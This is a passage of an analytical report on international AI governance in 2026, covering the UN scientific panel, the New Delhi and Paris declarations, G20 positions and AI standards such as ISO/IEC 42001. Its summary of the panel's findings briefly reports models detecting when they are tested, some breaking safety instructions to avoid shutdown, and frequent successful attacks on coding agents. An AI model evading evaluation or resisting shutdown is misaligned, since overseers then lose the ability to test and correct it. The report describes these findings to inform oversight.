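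An open call for the UN Panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. On 19 June he explained its working method to the General Assembly (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members split into seven working groups, which any member could join or observe, and the whole Panel met every week. After a retreat in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed an editorial team. At the end, each member could approve the text or have their disagreement stated in the report, so no one had a veto. The report records no disagreements.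 The Panel didn't need the UN's approval to publish its preliminary report on 1 July and present it to governments in Geneva the following week.

### What the two AI assessments found

Both groups concluded that AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for testing and controlling them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models to look for them. Attackers can also use AI to find bugs, and AI systems are themselves vulnerable. Some attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time.

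The Panel found safeguards weak at almost every stage. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and in laboratory settings some have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The Panel knows of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work.

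In February, Bengio and his co-authors had similarly reported that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Panel still says it cannot confidently assess the size of that risk or AI's effects on jobs and productivity.

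The two assessments share contributors and ideas, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be. Bengio and three other Panel members contributed to the 2026 safety report. The Panel also borrowed one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", from that report. The dilemma is that policymakers who wait for solid evidence may act too late, while those who act early may choose the wrong measure.

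### Government control, speed and independence

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to disown the result, but it is slow. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree even on a timetable for the next IPCC assessment. If a body like the IPCC had started work on AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its first report would be due between late 2028 and late 2029.

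The UN Panel wrote its report in about a month and a half and included figures through May, but still missed later events. At the launch press conference (also in UN Transcripts), a reporter pointed out that the US government had forced the withdrawal of two advanced Anthropic models and reinstated them only the night before. He asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to check models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

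The haste also shows in the text. The executive summary states, without naming a country, that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The main text gives the figure as roughly 60%, for the United States alone and compared with 1940. The slip is minor, but an outside review might well have caught it.

Shorter papers between the main reports can help keep an assessment current. Bengio's team published two such updates in autumn 2025, and the UN Panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. Oweke cautions that the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

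Scientists on a panel independent of governments can still face pressure to compromise on the lowest common denominator, as diplomats do. Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". However, the sign-off rule keeps a single dissenter from blocking a finding.

Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer states opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution let the Panel write its own rules of procedure, whereas member governments set the IPCC's rules.

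The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course, in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Readers would then see both the finding and the objection, whereas only people who compare drafts can see what was deleted from an IPCC summary. But footnotes could still delay publication if the council worked slowly.

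### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

A week after the Panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of companies or states. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that outsiders had no way to check this, but stressed that they had no evidence of capture.

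The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth) but does not give the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it includes no declarations of individual members' interests. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work primarily for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own models and then relies heavily on evidence from developers. The cybersecurity section supports this objection, since much of it draws on Anthropic's own account of its models, but some of the report's other evidence comes from outside the companies, including benchmark data from the research group Epoch AI.

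They also wanted to know how the Panel had handled disagreement and chosen its priorities. The Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. In their view, the report focuses too much on frontier models and catastrophic risk and too little on the everyday harms of existing systems. That is debatable, because the report covers deepfakes, children's safety and neglected languages at some length, and India had worried in June that the Panel might concentrate too much on harms. But the report does not explain how the Panel ranked its topics, so readers cannot settle the question.

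The Panel and the UN had answered some of these points before the critique appeared. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that members disclose conflicts of interest continuously, and that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. According to the UN's FAQ, the UN does not review or approve the findings, which partly answers the question of whether states filter them. The FAQ also confirms that the UN's digital technology office coordinates the Panel's staff. According to Oweke, governments had tried to avoid this arrangement because UN agencies compete for influence over AI.

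In September the dispute turned again to the Panel's donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported on links between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest makes private disclosure less convincing, even though it does not prove that anyone changed a finding.

The critics' strongest argument is for more disclosure. They propose public declarations of interest, a standing committee that can exclude members from particular topics, pooled funding and a clear separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. Public declarations would go further than the IPCC's practice, in which a committee reviews members' disclosures in confidence, but the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum,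 sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is not an opponent of the idea.

### Influence and policy recommendations

Several governments wanted the Panel to make recommendations as well as present evidence. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also hoped for practical recommendations. India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to stay out of policy. A reporter at the launch made the strongest case for recommendations, arguing that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act.

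In reply, Bengio cited the political disputes over IPCC summaries as an example of preferences distorting facts. But the IPCC does not recommend policies either. Delegates fight over its summaries because they control the wording, and they have no such control over the UN Panel's. The example therefore supports keeping governments out of the drafting more than it supports leaving recommendations out of the report.

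In practice the Panel comes close to making recommendations, because some of its statements involve judgements about what governments should want. It says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating individual pieces of content to regulating the design of whole systems, and it describes a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as a promising option.

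The IPCC's record shows that an assessment can change a later negotiated text without recommending anything. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC to report on what limiting warming to 1.5°C would involve. The IPCC found in October 2018 that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at a UN climate conference, although governments had approved its summary line by line. The 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact included both the 45% cut and net zero around mid-century.

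The report probably also contributed to a change in national law. After it appeared, Britain asked its climate advisers to reconsider its 2050 target, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Protests and the Paris Agreement added to the pressure for a higher target. Neither case shows how much emissions fell as a result.

In AI, the clearest example of influence comes from a body that did make recommendations. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue in September 2024. Governments included both in the Global Digital Compact that month and later set them up. Because the Compact came so soon after the advisers' final report, diplomats must have negotiated most of it while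 the advisers were still working, and ideas may have passed in both directions. The proposal was also fairly easy to accept because it called for new institutions but did not restrict any developer.

The 2018 climate report suggests how a scientific panel can be useful without prescribing policy. Governments chose the goal, and scientists worked out what it would require. Governments could ask the UN Panel a similar question, such as what access outside testers would need to check a developer's safety claims. The Panel has already offered to take on new tasks that member states set.

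## Declarations and policy recommendations by governments

Governments use declarations and recommendations to state their aims and to set tasks for scientific panels. These texts rarely create legal duties, so their value depends on how much governments promise in them and on what ministries do afterwards.

### From zero draft to final wording

The government that chairs or hosts a forum usually writes the first version of the text, which diplomats call the zero draft. Other governments send back deletions, additions and comments. The chair merges these into a new draft and puts disputed passages in square brackets. Negotiators try to agree on these passages and refer the rest to ministers or the leaders' personal representatives. Near the end, the chair may use a "silence procedure", which treats the text as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline.

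Governments do most of the work on declarations before the politicians arrive. A G20 working group spent a few months finalising the principles that innovation ministers adopted at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, according to a speech by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft of the declaration for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, from nine days before leaders met. The final version corrects some spelling and grammar and fills in the endorsers, but the substance is the same.

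Governments that disagree can still agree on a text by choosing a weaker verb. "Commit to" makes a promise, "recognise" expresses an opinion, and "take note of" only acknowledges that something exists. They can also add qualifiers such as "where appropriate", or describe both positions and leave the choice to each country. The G20 ministers took the last approach to copyright at Chapel Hill. Their statement says that both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright play a critical role in some members' legal systems, and it leaves each member to decide how they apply to AI. Governments can therefore cite this paragraph whether or not they require AI developers to ask authors for permission.

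If the gap is too wide, the chair can publish a statement on its own authority. South Africa did this after a G20 task force met in Cape Town, and the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) describes what "the meeting" noted and affirmed. A member can also accept only part of a text. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted the innovation text but objected, in the same week, to passages on trade imbalances and debt in a finance ministers' statement.

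Each extra member government is another that might object to a firm clause. If each has a 5% chance of refusing the clause, regardless of what the others do, it survives among *n* governments with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 63% for nine governments, 36% for 20 and about 1% for 88. In practice, governments don't decide independently. They follow allies, small delegations rarely hold out alone, and some drop an objection in return for a concession elsewhere. The odds in a large forum are therefore better than 1%, but a clause that would cost somebody money or limit their freedom of action is still much less likely to survive there than in a small one.

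### The New Delhi and Paris declarations compared

Two texts from 2026 fall near opposite ends of this range. Almost every major AI power endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the previous summit's statement. The AI Impact Summit's (2026) list of endorsers includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran.

Press reports give different numbers of endorsers, mainly because some states joined late and some writers counted organisations as countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two organisations. This matches the total of 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.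 Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Most of the other figures fit this sequence. The published list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the full 91 without IFAD. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, gives 91 countries, which counts the EU and IFAD as countries. Some accounts give 92, which the three late endorsements do not explain.

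The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security has far fewer signatories. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments as signatories on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı's earlier report left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The official list also has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Germany, India and the EU did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

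| Subject | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Access to AI, skills, growth, energy use | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models |
| Testing | Recognises a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Promises a common evaluation framework and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format |
| Developers | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" | Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, and be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use |
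| Outside checks | None | Independent evaluation, under the oversight of national authorities |
| Liability | None | Governments see a need for clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | None | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation |
| Sharing AI resources | Takes note of a voluntary charter on access | A general aim of wide availability |
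| Deadlines and follow-up body | None | None |

The governments "take note" of something six times in the New Delhi text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The endorsers say they are "committed" only to advancing their shared aspirations. Casovan welcomed the summit's emphasis on cooperation and shared tools as a change from 2025. That is a reasonable defence of the meeting, but a government could endorse the declaration without changing what it does.

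The Paris text is much more specific, but its firmest clauses have gaps too. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On alerts, the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. None of these commitments has a deadline. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office's readout of a call in which leaders discussed these matters, covers standards and the G20 but does not mention the declaration.

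Seven of the nine governments that signed in Paris, all but Bahrain and Sierra Leone, had also endorsed the New Delhi text. Those seven accepted far stronger language nine months later, in a voluntary group. This is fairly good evidence that the New Delhi text was weak because of its broad membership, not because those seven governments lacked ambition. It isn't conclusive, because India had designed its summit around development and several alarming incidents happened between the two agreements, including a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, one of the Paris signatories, that involved an autonomous AI agent.

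### The summary of the UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, produced an even weaker kind of text, a summary that its two co-chairs wrote and no government signed. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society alliance.

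*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found. The first is that AI has great promise if governments weigh its benefits against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can build, govern and benefit from AI. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection throughout a system's life. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The Paris signatories open with almost the same point, then say what each of them will do about it.

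Co-chairs can include an idea in a summary even if one powerful state dislikes it, because no delegation can veto a sentence as it could in a negotiated text. The disadvantage is that a government can later say, truthfully, that it never agreed to any of it.

The mandate also allows for a firmer outcome: after the second Dialogue in 2027, the co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings". Unlike the Geneva summary, these would have to survive objections, so they will probably be fewer and vaguer. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that a new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it, because a General Assembly resolution established it.

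Chatham House does not expect the process to constrain the United States or China. It sees more promise in linking existing initiatives so that other countries' rules become compatible, and highlights Costa Rica's proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages, but would not need to agree on how strict AI rules should be. A developer in a small country could then use one set of documents in several markets, which gives poorer countries a practical reason to take part.

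### Positions that limit a common text

On 23 September 2026 France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describe warnings and proposals but no resolution. The meeting is most useful for showing how far apart the main participants are.

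#### The United States

Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure", and that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States proposed, recommend that governments apply their existing sector rules, because existing regulators understand the context, and write new rules only to fill gaps. They also recommend that governments assessing a rule consider the benefits lost when adoption is delayed or forgone. The ministers' accompanying statement adds that consumers will determine through free competition which AI models best meet their needs.

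The negotiations at Chapel Hill also diluted the American position. Beforehand, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Neither the adopted principles nor the statement contains such a request, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the principles as including one. The nearest passages favour existing sector rules "where appropriate" and call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over technology policy, while allowing for international discussions.

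The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had some reason to say that "achieving consensus in the G20 is no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). But the consensus required very little of other members. Because the principles defer to each member's legal framework, the EU could accept them and keep its AI Act. Kratsios himself said that adopting them did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators.

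#### China

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". At Chapel Hill, the vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI standards and for a governance system based on broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Both officials promoted open-source AI, which Jiang described as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

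These positions also suit China's interests. Its companies release many of the strongest models that anyone can download, and developing countries, whose support China seeks, hold a majority in the UN General Assembly. China and the United States both endorsed a clause on sovereignty in September, but for different reasons. The United States wants to keep international bodies away from its companies, while China wants to prevent American-led groups from excluding it.

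#### The United Kingdom and the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out its four "guardrails" on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office:

- People can direct AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
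- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves useful ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. The leaders' summit that could adopt the Compact is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham thinks Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China make it an "honest broker". President Trump has called warnings of existential risk from AI a "HOAX", and Burnham has also promised him that Britain will take a measured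 approach.

The first and last guardrails are broad enough that few governments would openly oppose them. Independent checks are harder, because someone has to choose the experts and decide what they may see inside an American or Chinese laboratory. The September statement leaves those decisions to national policy. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico analysis, lists five obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions inside the British government, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

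Politico's analysis compares the plan with Gordon Brown's G20 presidency after the 2008 financial crisis, when leaders agreed to strengthen financial regulation. The precedent is imperfect because in 2009 every leader present had a banking or trade crisis at home, whereas governments still disagree about whether AI is an emergency. If the United States or China refuses, Britain could settle for a smaller coalition, and the Compact would then resemble the Paris Declaration.

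The British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids writing rules that Britain would soon have to change, but it also lets the most reluctant G20 member delay British law. Britain would also have more credibility in asking other governments to bind their companies if it had already bound its own.

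#### Developing countries

For practical reasons, many developing countries put access and capacity ahead of safety rules, a preference governments also showed in the UN consultations. Chatham House describes a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, neither of which the countries using them fully control. A text that restricts frontier developers would not reduce that dependence and might make the models more expensive.

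Developing countries don't all take the same position. Liberia's ambassador to the UN, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitation could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe", and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. A stronger text is attractive to governments like these if it also gives them test results and expertise they couldn't produce themselves. The Paris Declaration refers to making evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, but provides no money for this.

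#### Companies

The executives who addressed the Security Council asked for more international rules than the American government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned and monitored, and called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, methods for verifying them, and shared tests for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who worried more about concentrated power, called for wider use of open-source tools and a requirement that companies share full records of what their agents do.

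Each of the three proposals suits its proposer's business to some extent. A single global test costs a large developer less than twenty national tests would, and Hugging Face hosts open models. This self-interest does not make the proposals wrong, but it helps explain why companies agree on common standards more easily than on openness. The companies also asked governments to act, but none named a limit that would stop its own next model.

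#### Campaigners for binding red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines goes further than any of these positions. More than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and other public figures backed it at its launch in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. Examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the scientific panel they now co-chair cannot recommend such bans.

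The campaigners argue that voluntary promises break down under competition, and that governments can agree on a few extreme dangers without settling the rest of AI policy. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a signatory cited the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. But a ban on a capability requires a test for that capability and access for inspectors. With less than a month left before the campaign's deadline, no forum has adopted such an agreement.

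A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei suggested, is probably the easiest red line to agree on. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop these weapons by any means, so most states would give up almost nothing by agreeing. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless governments also agreed on verification, which the convention lacks.

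### Uptake of the OECD principles

The OECD has had a general recommendation on AI for longer than any other forum. In May 2019 its members and several other governments adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, on inclusive growth and wellbeing, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability, along with five pieces of policy advice. A month later the G20, whose members include China, India and Russia, drew on the same principles in an annex to a ministerial statement, which AGORA's *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* summarises. The Chapel Hill ministers acknowledged the G20 principles again in 2026.

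Uptake of a principle such as transparency is hard to measure because almost any AI policy can count as an example. The OECD's definition of an AI system is much easier to trace, since lawmakers often copy its wording. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to cover systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs, to account for generative AI, and dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives.

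| Legal text | Relation to the OECD definition |
|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Nearly the same words as the 2019 version |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 2023 version, slightly rearranged |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 2023 version, nearly word for word |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | 2023 version, shortened |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Core of the 2023 version, applied to an "AI model" |
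| Japan's AI promotion act, 2025 | Its own definition, based on human abilities such as reasoning |

There is some evidence that the OECD changed the outcome in the European case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already used part of the OECD's wording, but it also relied on a list of programming techniques that lawmakers would have had to keep up to date. The final Act has no such list, and according to its preamble, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The OECD published its revision about a month before EU negotiators reached their political deal in December 2023, so they had a recent, widely accepted text to use.

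A definition is among the easiest things for a forum to spread, because it imposes no duty by itself, and a legislature that borrows it saves time and makes its law easier for foreign companies to understand. Laws that share a definition can still differ in what they cover. The EU's Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on many others, while SB 53 deals only with the developers of very large models. The spread of the definition is strong evidence of uptake for one sentence, but much weaker evidence of uptake for the ten principles and recommendations around it.

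### Compliance scores for the G7 and G20

Two research groups at the University of Toronto publish the best-known scores for whether G7 and G20 members keep their summit promises. Each year the researchers pick priority commitments from the much larger number in the leaders' texts and define what would count as compliance with each. Analysts, many of them students, then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. They award +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none.

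The researchers average these marks, then add one and divide by two to get a percentage. If 12 of 20 members score +1 on a commitment, six score 0 and two score −1, the average is (12 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.5 and the published figure is 75%. Only 60% of members complied fully in this example, so the percentage is not the share of members that complied. A score of 50% could mean that every member did half of what it promised, or that half the members did everything and the rest did nothing.

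Scores for both groups have mostly fallen between about 70% and 90% in recent years. They are useful for comparing members or subjects within the same exercise, and anyone can challenge a score because the evidence is published. But they have serious weaknesses as a measure of what summits achieve. The choice of commitments affects the average, and a trivial promise can count as much as a demanding one. Analysts depend heavily on government announcements, which are better evidence that a programme exists than that it works. A year is also often too short to pass a law.

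Vague promises are also easier to keep. At Chapel Hill, ministers said they aimed to "identify and pilot high-value use cases" for AI in public services. Most of their governments were already running such pilots, so they would probably score well in a compliance study. Compliance with a promise to let outsiders test every frontier model before release might be far lower, yet that promise might still change more behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection about high compliance with treaties, and it applies at least as strongly to communiqués.

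Researchers could deal with part of the problem by recording what each government did before it signed. For the Paris Declaration, they could check now which of the nine governments publish evaluation results and protect AI whistleblowers, then check again in a year or two. Comparable governments that did not sign, such as Germany, could serve as a rough control group.

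## Technical standards and common testing methods

The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised a common evaluation framework, but engineers and auditors cannot use one until somebody writes it down in detail. Standards bodies produce most such documents. Technical experts, many of them company employees, draft them, and no single country can block the result.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to publication

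ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, wrote it. Each country has one national body, such as BSI in Britain. National bodies that join a committee as participating members must vote and contribute to its work, while others can observe or stay out. All national bodies can vote in the last two ballots on a draft standard.

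The current rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), divides a project into six main stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time and vote under the 2026 rules | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | 12 weeks; two-thirds of those voting, and four or five must supply experts | Probably 2020 |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period or vote | From about 2020 |
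| Committee | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | By 2022 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | Under way in November 2022 |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final draft | 6 weeks; same thresholds | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
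| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |

Suppose 30 participating members and ten other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft. Twenty participating members and all ten other bodies vote yes, and ten participating members vote no. The draft passes, because exactly two-thirds of participating members support it and exactly a quarter of all votes are negative. One more "no" would defeat it. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments don't count. The United States and China each have one vote, so neither can stop a standard alone.

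The catalogue entry for the finished standard, ISO/IEC (2023), lists a due date of 26 August 2023. If the project had the usual three-year limit, the committee accepted it in August 2020 and took about three years and four months to finish it. Under today's rules, the votes and consultations take at least 38 weeks in total (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), so experts spend most of the time drafting and answering comments. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

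British readers could comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 from 14 November 2022 (BSI, *BS ISO/IEC 42001*, 2022) until 2 January 2023 (AI Standards Hub). OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, so the experts had designed most of the standard before general-purpose chatbots became widespread, although national bodies could still ask for changes.

### What the standard requires and leaves out

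An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and assess the impact of its AI systems. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct failures. The final draft, ISO/IEC (2023), covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI. An outside certifier can check compliance and issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

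The standard has no thresholds for dangerous capability. Two developers might each find that a new model gives a novice some help with growing a pathogen. Both would have to assess the risk, decide what to do about it and document the decision. But each sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could release its model and the other could withhold it, and both could keep their certificates. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has a working process for managing risk, but weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

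The standard sets no capability threshold, partly because the same text has to suit both a bank's credit-scoring tool and a frontier model. A threshold would also need an agreed way of measuring the capability, which didn't exist in 2023 and mostly still doesn't.

Another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 42102, is more relevant to the problem. ISO describes it as a framework for characterising the methods and capabilities of AI systems. It would give developers and testers common descriptions but would not set limits. In October 2024 the subcommittee postponed its publication by nine months, to April 2027, and Britain objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

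### The ITU and Europe's late standards

The ITU writes its standards in study groups that include both governments and companies. Members can approve most technical texts about two months after a study group agrees on them. Texts with regulatory implications go through a slower procedure in which a single government can block them. The ITU is therefore better suited to standardising formats, benchmarks and communication between AI agents than to limiting what models may do. Participants in a workshop described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* similarly wanted "primarily technical" standards that respect national laws. Tanner and colleagues report that one study group has begun work on AI benchmarking.

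CEN and CENELEC, Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC, are more closely tied to the law. The European Commission can ask them for "harmonised" standards that turn a law's general duties into technical requirements. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. Companies can choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show that they comply with the law in another way.

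In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, due by April 2025. The joint CEN-CENELEC committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. It could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to defer the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and gave the missing standards as a main reason. The EU finalised the deferral in summer 2026, moving these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

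The late standards contributed to the deferral, but they were probably not the only cause. Large European companies had lobbied for a pause, the American government had criticised the Act, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce it. The duties could also have applied without harmonised standards, and the Commission had the power to write its own specifications instead. Still, it is hard to defend fining companies for breaking rules before the standards explaining how to comply are finished, so even supporters of the Act had a reason to accept more time.

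JTC 21 is also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, separately from its standards for the Act. The international text already exists, but adoption is scheduled to take more than two years. The project began in September 2025, according to DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists publication for January 2028, a month after the deferred duties are due to start.

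### How trade law adds force

World trade law can push a government towards a voluntary standard that it never supported. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a mandatory rule about products must base it on a relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as safety. If it follows the standard, a WTO panel will presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise.

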